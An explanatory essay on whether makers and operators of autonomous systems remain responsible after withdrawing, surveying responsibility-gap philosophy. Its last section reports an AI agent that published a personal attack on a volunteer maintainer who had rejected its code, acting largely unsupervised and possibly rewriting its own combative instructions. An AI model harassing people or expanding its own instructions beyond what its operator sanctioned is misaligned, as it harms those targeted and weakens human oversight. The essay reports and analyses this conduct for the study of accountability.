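# Whether a creator can withdraw from an autonomous system and remain responsible for it

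## What it means to withdraw and to stay responsible

An autonomous system selects its own actions for long stretches without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a spectrum from advisory systems, whose recommendations a person still has to carry out, to systems that decide and act.

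An autonomous system can keep running after its makers stop looking after it, for example because a company loses interest in the product, sells the division that built it or goes bankrupt. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have asked what the maker still owes in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists questions that computing has raised, including how long developers stay accountable for the harm their products do.

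An invented case illustrates the definitions. A manufacturer sells forty delivery robots to a supermarket. The robots work out their own routes by trial and error and keep learning after the sale. For three years, a team of eight at the manufacturer reads fault reports, sends out software updates and can stop any robot remotely. Then the manufacturer closes the team, and the robots keep delivering. Seven months later, one robot takes a cycle path behind a school because it has learned that this saves ninety seconds. It knocks down a cyclist, who breaks a wrist.

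### Creator, operator and user

The manufacturer in this story is the creator, the organisation that designed and built the system. The supermarket is the operator because it set these robots running and can direct them or switch them off. Customers who order groceries are users. The cyclist has none of these roles and never agreed to anything.

With ordinary machines, the line between the manufacturer's responsibility and the operator's is fairly easy to find. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the operating manual passes control to the operator by listing what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so an owner who burns the house down while using the candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The robots differ from ordinary machines because their manual cannot list the routes they will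 learn.

An AI product can have more than one creator. For example, a developer trains a language model, and a travel agency uses it to build a booking agent that takes travellers' typed requests. The developer created the model, while the agency created the finished system and also operates it. A traveller who runs an agent on a private account, with private instructions, is both its operator and its user.

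The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction using different terms. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider is roughly the creator, and the deployer is roughly the operator. The Act uses "operator" much more broadly, and in the European Commission's *Article 3* the term covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

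The creator's role can also pass to another company. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, counts as its provider under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. If the supermarket had retrained the robots itself, the manufacturer could argue that the supermarket had become their provider.

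### Five ways of leaving

Withdrawal means that a creator or operator stops supervising the system, stops maintaining it or gives up the power to intervene in it. Closing the team could have meant any of these.

The manufacturer may have only stopped monitoring its fleet. Nobody reads the fault reports, though the servers still receive them and an engineer could still halt the fleet. This weakens the manufacturer's control more than it seems to, because people can only stop what they know about. Matthias observed that an autonomous agent acts beyond its creator's view. The creator may therefore not learn of a fault until much later.

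A manufacturer can stop maintaining its robots while still monitoring them. It can read every report and still send no updates, stock no spare batteries and leave the maps as they were in the year of the sale, so that the software falls out of date as the town changes.

A manufacturer can also give up the power to stop or change the system, and this may be impossible to undo. Suppose the robots accept remote commands only with a digital signature proving their source. Once the manufacturer destroys the secret key that produces the signature, its engineers can never again halt the fleet remotely, even if they still monitor it closely. Supermarket staff may still be able to switch off each robot by hand, so a system can remain under someone's control after its creator has lost control of it.

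In a handover, a named successor, such as another robotics firm, takes over the system and acquires the key, the records and perhaps some of the eight engineers. Finally, the manufacturer may dissolve. It then has nobody to read reports, and the cyclist has no company to sue.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is just as ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the word's meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and five meanings matter in the cyclist's case.

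In the least demanding sense, being responsible for a harm means having caused it. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The manufacturer's design meets this test, but so do the supermarket's decision to buy robots and the cyclist's choice of path. Causation alone therefore does little to distinguish the manufacturer's responsibility from that of the supermarket or the cyclist.

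An actor owes others an account of their reasons if they meet three conditions. They must have helped to cause the event, must have been able in practice to choose otherwise, and must have been able to foresee the consequences. Porter and colleagues stress that a request for reasons is not yet an accusation. The answer may also help to prevent the next accident. For example, the directors might explain that they closed the team after three years without an injury and warned the supermarket in writing.

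Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty, or of the care that others could reasonably expect. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate, and the law can impose it with or without fault. In negligence, the most common route in English-speaking countries, the cyclist would have to show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covered. Strict product liability requires a defect in the product but does not require carelessness.

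The remaining sense of responsibility is duty, which is what someone must do about the system from now on, such as monitor it, warn people, repair it or stop it. On the morning after the accident, thirty-nine other robots are still out delivering, and some may have learned the same shortcut. Somebody ought to deal with that before any court decides who was to blame.

These senses depend on one another, because blame and negligence both presuppose a duty that somebody failed to perform. If closing the team ended the manufacturer's duty to monitor the system, then failing to monitor it seven months later breached no duty, and the cyclist's lawyer has to rely on the manufacturer's earlier conduct in designing, selling or withdrawing from the system. But a duty alone does not establish blame or negligence. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation for suggesting that liability always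 follows from a person's role, since a system can behave unexpectedly and cause harm even when everyone involved did their job.

Companies have long tried to separate some of these senses to their own advantage. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described "ownership without liability", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with software licences that assert the manufacturer's ownership but disclaim any accountability for how well the product works. A robot maker could likewise stop maintaining its code but keep the rights to it.

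The table lists the senses of responsibility that each kind of withdrawal threatens, either by giving the manufacturer an argument that it isn't responsible for later harm or by leaving it unable to act.

| Kind of withdrawal | Senses it threatens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasing to watch | Having to explain, blame, duty | The manufacturer can plead ignorance, and it cannot warn of faults it never sees |
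| Ceasing to maintain | Duty | The staff and parts that repairs need disappear |
| Giving up the power to stop or change the system | Blame, duty | The manufacturer could not have prevented the collision and cannot prevent the next one |
| Handover | Having to explain, blame, liability, duty | The manufacturer can point to its successor, which now holds the records and the controls |
| Ceasing to exist | Having to explain, blame, liability, duty | No firm remains to answer, pay or act |

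The table omits causation because nothing a manufacturer does later changes the fact that it designed and sold the system. Some of the threats are also weaker than they look. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the manufacturer chose to stop monitoring the system. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be practically achievable for whoever bears it, but a manufacturer without its key can still fulfil some duties by telephoning the supermarket.

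Withdrawal also changes who is closest to the system when something goes wrong. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues note that the engineering failures behind the crash were also well documented. When a creator has withdrawn completely, the tendency to blame whoever remains is presumably even stronger.

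### Transfer and delegation

A manufacturer that hands over its robots is free only of the duties it transfers to someone else. If it delegates a duty, someone else performs it, but the manufacturer still answers for it.

Private law has long dealt with this distinction, mostly in connection with debts. According to Baum (2012), in *Transfer of Obligation*, European legal systems let a new debtor replace the old one only if the creditor consents. Consent is required because the new debtor may be less able or less willing to perform. Without it, the newcomer can still promise the old debtor to do the work, but this changes nothing for the creditor. The newcomer can also join as a second debtor, in which case both are bound. When the parties leave it unclear which they meant, one set of European model rules presumes that the newcomer has joined and the old debtor remains bound.

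American sales law treats delegation similarly. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-210*, the state's version of a Uniform Commercial Code rule, a party to a contract may usually perform through a delegate but remains bound to perform and liable for any breach.

Under the consent rule, the supermarket can free the manufacturer from its maintenance contract by agreeing to accept a successor. The cyclist could agree too, once there was a claim for a broken wrist, since Baum notes that obligations arising from a civil wrong can also be transferred. But before the accident, nobody knew whose consent to ask for. It is hard to see how two firms could agree between themselves to end a duty of care towards everyone who might cross a robot's path.

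Writers on AI often use "delegation" more loosely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines its subject as the allocation of tasks together with a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", so it does not separate giving an agent authority from giving it responsibility. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, does make that distinction. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires, but Alice is the agent's accountable owner throughout.

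That second usage fits better with the standard view of machines. An AI system is neither a legal person nor, on the dominant philosophical view, a moral agent, so it can have tasks but no duties. Porter and colleagues conclude that talk of transferring moral responsibility to such a system is illegitimate, and warn that people may use such talk to escape their own responsibility. When the manufacturer delegated route-finding to its robots, it could not also have transferred the duty to find safe routes.

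### Three claims that cannot all be true

The central puzzle about withdrawal comes from three claims that all sound right:

- People are responsible only for what they control (the control condition).
- A creator who has withdrawn no longer controls the system (the loss claim).
- That creator is still responsible for what the system does (the persistence claim).

Anyone who accepts two of them has to reject the other.

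The control condition is appealing in simple cases, such as when we stop blaming a woman for treading on our toes because we learn that somebody pushed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the principle as a matter of degree, so that the less control someone had over an outcome, the less we may judge them morally for it. It then shows how demanding the principle is with the example of two otherwise careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people would judge the two drivers differently, but by the control condition they deserve the same blame. So would two manufacturers that closed identical teams, even if only one manufacturer's robots ever encountered a cyclist.

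The loss claim is clearly true of a manufacturer that has destroyed its key, but doubtful for one that has only stopped reading reports. Much of the case for the persistence claim is that, if it were false, a firm could get rid of its responsibilities by abandoning them.

Those who reject the persistence claim say that a creator who has truly withdrawn from a system is no longer responsible for it. They must then either find someone else who is responsible for the harms it causes or accept that some of those harms will fall into what Matthias called a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed.

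Those who reject the loss claim must argue that the creator kept the kind of control that responsibility requires. The manufacturer, for example, could rehire its engineers next week. Even if it could not, it controlled whether and on what terms it left, and that may be enough control for it to remain responsible.

One can weaken the control condition by letting earlier control suffice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a drunk driver who was in no state to choose at the moment of the crash but did choose to drink. One can also apply the condition only to blame, and not to liability or duty, in which case the manufacturer might be blameless and still owe the cyclist money. Or one can drop the condition and base responsibility on something else, such as having created the risk or profited from it.

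People who argue about these answers usually compare autonomous systems with older creations that outlast their makers' control. An engineer who sells a machine may still owe its buyers a warning when a defect is discovered years later. Parents direct their child's choices less and less, and they expect their responsibility to end gradually. After the founder of an institution leaves or dies, the rules they wrote continue to bind people they never met.

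## Does responsibility end when control ends?

The best-known argument that responsibility ends when control ends comes from Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The manufacturers in his examples may still be in business and paying attention, but they lose control because their machines keep learning, not because they withdraw. If he is right, a manufacturer that later closes its monitoring team changes little about its responsibility, because it had already lost most of the control on which that responsibility depended.

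### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. Controlling a machine requires the ability to predict what it will do and to influence it.
3. The makers of learning machines cannot do this for particular actions, and the operators often cannot either.
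4. Society will go on using such machines.
5. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias supports the first premise with the example of a Mars rover. A technician steers it from Earth, but it falls into a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician. Society bears the loss, as it does through taxes and insurance after other accidents that are nobody's fault.

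Suppose instead that the rover learns. It films the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, no command from the technician led it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars.

Prediction matters more in the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold it responsible.

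Matthias supports the third premise with a short history of programming. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so engineers can test how it behaves but cannot look up what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error while it works, so its maker has to permit errors. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator of software organisms".

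Operators may be unable to supervise these systems either. Nobody can supervise sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time, and a rural clinic that uses a cancer-diagnosis system because it has no pathologist cannot check the diagnoses. Matthias still expects society to keep such machines because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Two of his footnotes show where the argument is most open to attack. In one, he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. In the other, he considers a manufacturer that can predict its lifts' performance statistically, for example that 97% of them will operate within 1% of their best performance. He replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are often held responsible for risks they could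 only estimate, as a builder would be for leaving loose bricks on a scaffold without knowing which passer-by they would hit.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers liability as well as blame. That conclusion goes too far, since strict liability does not require control. His later chapter *From coder to creator* proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility, which partly separates it from moral responsibility.

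### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they want to surrender, but kills them perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

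The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. Otherwise, they have two defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. A truly autonomous weapon can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

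The commanding officer is a better candidate for responsibility while the weapon is merely unpredictable, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But Sparrow argues that holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear full responsibility.

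Matthias and Sparrow draw different practical conclusions. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. His argument therefore does not permit makers to withdraw from a system, because if nobody will be able to answer for it after its release, that is a reason not to release it.

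Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer by signing a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call this scapegoating. Their objection is convincing if the volunteer is supposed to deserve blame, but much weaker if they only promise to explain and pay for any harm. A manufacturer could make such a promise when it withdraws.

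### Control at an earlier time

Matthias and Sparrow both look for control at the time the machine acts. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, challenges this with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at that moment, but knew the risk and chose to drive, so most people would still hold them responsible. Similarly, someone who uses a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will crash, but does know that it might hit a cyclist. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

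Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, a doctoral thesis (Porter, 2021), applies it to makers as well as users. Porter points out that people can be responsible for their own loss of control either by causing it or by going ahead when they know it is coming. A drunk driver does both, first by drinking and then by driving. The makers of an autonomous system also do both, since they design it to decide without them and then release it.

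Porter bases responsibility on the decision to delegate, which has three levels. Engineers set the limits within which the system will act, regulators approve it for a particular use, and a user hands it a task. Porter calls all of them principals. Starting something does not by itself make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who sets up a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But principals also authorise the machine to act in their place, so Porter concludes that they must answer for the harm it causes as if they had acted personally.

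Answering for a harm in this sense means justifying the decision behind it, and a good enough justification removes the blame. To meet Porter's standard, the principals must not have been negligent, and they must have considered moral questions when assessing the risk, such as whether it falls unfairly on certain people. The system's purpose must also be good enough to justify exposing others to that risk. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta takes her self-driving car to the supermarket, and it hits a child whom its sensors missed among the striped shadows of trees. Porter suggests that even if nobody was negligent, Jacinta may deserve blame if she used the car only for convenience and the pleasure of new technology.

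This standard seems too severe, since people impose small risks on one another for convenience whenever they drive. Porter replies that the risks from autonomous systems are morally serious because the systems can behave in surprising ways that nobody can correct in time. But the rest of the argument does not depend on this standard. One can accept that principals must justify their decision to delegate while allowing them more excuses than Porter does.

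Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to a related proposal that anyone who uses a machine knowing it might go wrong is responsible if it does. They argue that a tourist who knows muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. However, the tourist risks their own safety and a criminal does the harm, whereas a robot manufacturer exposes strangers to a risk it created.

The law can point the same way. California now bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

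Tracing is particularly useful for thinking about withdrawal because a maker usually has control both when it releases the system and when it decides to leave. Before destroying its key, the delivery-robot manufacturer could choose whom to warn and whether to leave the supermarket another way to stop the fleet.

### Taking responsibility without blame

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that the makers of autonomous systems may be blameless but argues that they must take responsibility anyway. The argument begins with a child who angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but other people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves.

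Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one agent's influence ends and another's behaviour begins. Parents are entangled with their children because their past choices helped shape how the children behave. Engineers are entangled with an AI system because they chose its training data, defined what counts as success and decided when its training was complete. If the system causes harm, they should therefore do much of what a guilty person would have to do, which might include apologising, compensating the victims, explaining what happened and changing the system to prevent a recurrence.

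On this reply, blame requires control, but some other kinds of responsibility do not. Several of Goetze's other examples support this because they involve people who had no control. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own has reason to try to make things right, and a bigot's relative may apologise for what the bigot said. A maker can therefore still have such duties when it no longer controls its system.

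Goetze and Sparrow both compare makers to parents but reach opposite conclusions, partly because Goetze's main example is a young child, while Sparrow is thinking of children who have left their parents' care. The comparison cannot settle whether responsibility ends when control ends without an account of what parents owe as their children grow up, which philosophers also dispute.

### Blameless accidents and crowds of responsible people

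Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that these machines create no responsibility gap. In their view, some harms from machines are blameless, and blame for the others falls indirectly on the designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real fault is building machines whose risks are morally unacceptable. They say such a machine has a "control gap", meaning that it falls short of the control that a person who responds properly to reasons would exercise.

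Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that low risk does not turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than colleagues is still responsible for any moral wrong they commit. But unlike the machine, the employee is a person who can act wrongly. If the machine's makers and users all behaved well, it is hard to say who committed a wrong that low risk would need to excuse.

Withdrawal raises a different problem for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp because risk changes over time. The delivery robots may have been safe enough when eight engineers read fault reports and much less safe seven months after the team closed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's standard therefore has to cover the years after the maker leaves, including the chance that nobody will maintain the machine.

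Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. Kiener means responsibility as answerability, which is owing others an explanation. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. For example, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own must still face the child's family and explain what happened, because dismissing the death as bad luck would further insult the family.

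Applied to AI, this test makes a great many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a short break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip coincide. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole accident, because each person's answerability does not shrink as more people become involved.

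Victims cannot realistically demand answers from every engineer, tester and regulator, but singling out a few would be arbitrary. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke similarly object that spreading responsibility across everyone in a group risks leaving nobody accountable. Kiener suggests that people can resolve the dilemma by volunteering to take responsibility, since it is not unjust to hold a volunteer responsible. Withdrawal makes this harder because the people who might have volunteered may have left.

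A maker is still answerable after it leaves, though. Closing the team does not change the fact that the manufacturer contributed to the collision by designing the robots, or that it had a duty to guard against collisions while designing them.

### Three makers

These views can be tested on three kinds of maker. The first is the careful maker in one of Porter's examples, where engineers worked with physical therapists to develop a robot that helps care-home residents stand up. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. The other two are versions of the delivery-robot manufacturer. One deliberately destroys the key that lets it stop the fleet. The other keeps the key but loses interest and stops reading fault reports.

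Most of the verdicts in the table apply the authors' principles to cases they did not discuss.

| View | Careful maker | Maker that destroys the key | Maker that stops caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias and Sparrow | Nobody to blame | No excuse, since it could have kept control | Blame for harms it could have foreseen and stopped |
| Porter | Must justify releasing the robot; no blame if its purpose justified the risk | Blame if it knowingly made the robots more dangerous | Must still justify releasing the robots |
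| Goetze | No blame, but must make amends | Blame, and must make amends | Must make amends, though perhaps with weaker reason |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | No blame if the risk was acceptable | Indirect blame if the risk became unacceptable | Indirect blame if the risk became unacceptable |
| Kiener | Must answer to Tom | Must answer, with blame if the answers reveal fault | Must answer, whether or not it cares |

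The careful maker is the best case for those who believe in the gap. Every reply offers Tom something, such as an explanation or an apology, but none guarantees that anyone deserves blame. Porter accepts this and writes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility". Defenders of the gap think something is still missing. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe the worry as a mismatch between people's desire to hold someone responsible and the absence of anyone who is. They also note that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) accused those who dismiss the gap of underestimating how much advanced AI challenges existing practices.

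Their own solution is to hold the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise the rights of others, so it can act only under a right that its user lends it. The care home would then be responsible for Tom's injuries. This gives Tom someone to hold responsible, but the care home could not have foreseen the accident any more than the engineers could. The solution would also suit a maker who wanted to withdraw, because responsibility would fall on the user.

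*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* questions whether a gap in blame would matter much. One purpose of blame is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which people can also do in other ways, such as holding a funeral. The point about repair is plausible while the maker still maintains the system. After the maker withdraws, there may be no programmer to repair it, so a gap in blame does more harm.

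The manufacturer that destroys its key is the easiest to judge. Matthias objected to blaming people for machines over which they "could not have sufficient control", but this manufacturer could have kept control. Porter says that engineers who knowingly remove a critical safety mechanism to improve performance are obviously to blame. The verdict could change if the manufacturer had a good reason, such as evidence that thieves were about to steal the key and take over the fleet. The manufacturer would then have to show that the robots were safer without the key than with it.

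A maker that stops caring is the hardest case for Goetze's view that entanglement comes in degrees. On this view, the more important a connection is to someone's identity, the stronger their reason to take responsibility. Parents usually have stronger reasons than citizens do, because being a parent usually matters more to people than their nationality. Goetze also says that the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime should do more than blame their child, "unless they were quite estranged". A manufacturer that stopped caring about its robots might claim to be estranged from them too.

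If identity means what a person cares about, this claim has some force, and indifference reduces what a person owes. A devoted engineer would owe the cyclist more than a cynical one who had done the same work. Goetze could avoid this result by treating identity as a matter of role. Parents who lose interest in a young child are still its parents, and a manufacturer that loses interest is still the firm that designed and sold the robots. Part of Goetze's case already supports this reading, because the makers' choices remain built into the system and the makers are often best placed to correct it. But the strength of the duty would then depend on what the maker did and can still do, and identity would add little to the explanation.

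A further difficulty is that Goetze discusses employees who should perhaps apologise for their employer, but does not explain what a company's own identity would be. If it is the company's brand or line of business, the directors could weaken the duty by changing the name or selling a division. If only individuals can be entangled, the duty falls on the eight engineers, who may have lost their jobs and their access to the servers, while the company that closed the team keeps the money it saved. Porter also assigns responsibility to individuals and teams, but accepts that the same reasoning could apply to companies if they are agents of the right kind.

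A company's duties rest more firmly on its conduct than on its identity. The manufacturer sold the robots, led the supermarket to rely on its updates and then closed the team. A change in what the directors care about doesn't change those facts.

### Duties that replace the duty to stop

Even a maker that is plainly at fault may be unable to stop its system. Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On this view, if the manufacturer has destroyed its only means of stopping the robots, it has no duty to stop them now.

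But the principle that no one is obliged to do the impossible excuses less than a departing manufacturer might hope. The manufacturer could still have had a duty not to destroy the key, and may deserve blame for destroying it. Similarly, a borrower who gambles away the rent money cannot pay on Friday, but is still to blame for gambling. The principle also doesn't remove liability, since a firm can pay for an injury that it could not have prevented. And it doesn't apply to a manufacturer that kept its key and could rehire its engineers, because that manufacturer is still able to act.

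The manufacturer may also owe something in place of stopping the robots. Kiener takes this idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but did not should take them tomorrow. If that is impossible, the parent should make it up to them another way, or at least apologise.

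The purpose of the original duty helps to identify the best substitute for it. The manufacturer's duty to stop a dangerous robot was meant to protect people from injury, so the closest substitutes are other ways to prevent injuries. It should telephone the supermarket and ask staff to switch the robots off by hand. If they do not know how, it should send instructions or pay someone who does. It can also give its technical records to another robotics firm that can repair the fleet. The manufacturer still has a duty to pay the cyclist and explain what went wrong, but doing so does not protect anyone else from injury.

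Gardner thought that the reason to act still applies even when someone was justified in not acting on it. A manufacturer that was justified in destroying its key, for example because a theft was imminent, may therefore deserve no blame but still have to warn people. Substitutes such as warnings do not depend on guilt, so they are useful when nobody can agree whether the manufacturer did wrong.

"Ought implies can" limits substitute duties too. A manufacturer cannot warn customers if it has deleted their addresses, or explain a decision that nobody recorded. Porter answers a similar objection, that there may be too many principals to find, by suggesting that the people who make the final decisions should have to name themselves and document their reasoning. Under the same approach, a maker that intends to leave would have to preserve the records, tell the operator how to stop the system and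 set money aside for claims. A firm that intends to dissolve has to do all of this beforehand.

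## An AI agent left to run by its operator

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Unlike the makers in Matthias's examples, its operator still had control and could switch it off, but had largely stopped supervising it.

### The attack

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and had an account on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the proposal. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

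The agent responded with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In the post, it complained that Shambaugh had closed the request even though nothing was wrong with the code, and it accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its changes.

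The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written by the man the agent attacked, uses GitHub activity data to work out when the agent was active. A reader helped him with the analysis. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after it started and an apology later in the same period, but the attack stayed online.

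The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quoted their statement in a later post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in which it would find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to manage its own schedule and to blog often, so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it told them someone had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

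The operator described their involvement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it only to act more professionally. Shambaugh noted that the operator never explained why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The operator published this agent's file, which called it a "scientific programming God" and included these lines:

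- "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!"
- "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."
- "This file is yours to evolve."

The file also contained instructions to champion free speech and to resist pressure from people and other AIs. Because the agent could rewrite the file, either the operator or the agent may have written the combative lines. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, but this file contained only plain English and no instruction to harm anyone.

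### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. He put the chance that the operator ordered the attack, or expected and approved it, at 20%. He gave a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI or prompted a chatbot to write it.

Shambaugh's main evidence for the first explanation is that the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. The posts also read like AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. But the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and may also have wanted attention or money. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading widely, though Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists unconnected to the operator.

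Outsiders cannot verify the operator's statement. The operator is anonymous, and the only available logs cover what the agent did on GitHub, not what the operator told it. The agent's blog carried a matching but incomplete copy of the instruction file, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the match proves little. Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone claiming to be the agent's operator to post a secret key from one of its accounts. That test can show who controls an account, but not what they told the agent to do. The statement also contains the line "I did tell it what to say", which is probably a slip for "did not".

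How much blame the operator deserves for the attack depends on which explanation is true. If they ordered it, they are as much to blame as anyone who attacks someone deliberately. If the agent acted alone, they were at most careless, and any blame is for delegating so much to it. Their duties after the attack depend much less on the explanation. Once they knew about the post, they should have taken it down, whoever or whatever had written it.

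The operator cannot appeal to the control condition at this stage. They may not have known about the attack when it appeared, but the agent soon told them about the complaints, and they could still stop the agent. According to a comment posted from the agent's account, operators can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. But this operator could also have deleted the post, required the agent to ask before publishing anything else, or shut it down. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

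### What the operator, the software's author and the model providers could have done

Others besides the operator could have prevented the attack or limited its effects. OpenClaw's author wrote the software, and several AI companies supplied the models the agent used.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Write calmer instructions, stop the agent from changing them and approve posts about named people | Delete the post, apologise, stop the agent and release its logs |
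| Author of the agent software | Make human approval the default for public posts and for changes to an agent's instructions | Change the defaults in later versions and warn other users |
| Model providers | Train models to refuse to write personal attacks and look for agents that harass people | Find and suspend the operator's account, and preserve its records |

OpenClaw's default instruction file invites agents to modify it. If the combative lines came from the agent's own edits, this default contributed to the attack. OpenClaw's author could change the default for future users but probably could not stop this agent, which ran on a virtual machine under the operator's control. Unlike the delivery-robot manufacturer that destroyed its key, the author of such software may never have had one. The author therefore has to take most precautions against harm before anyone installs the software.

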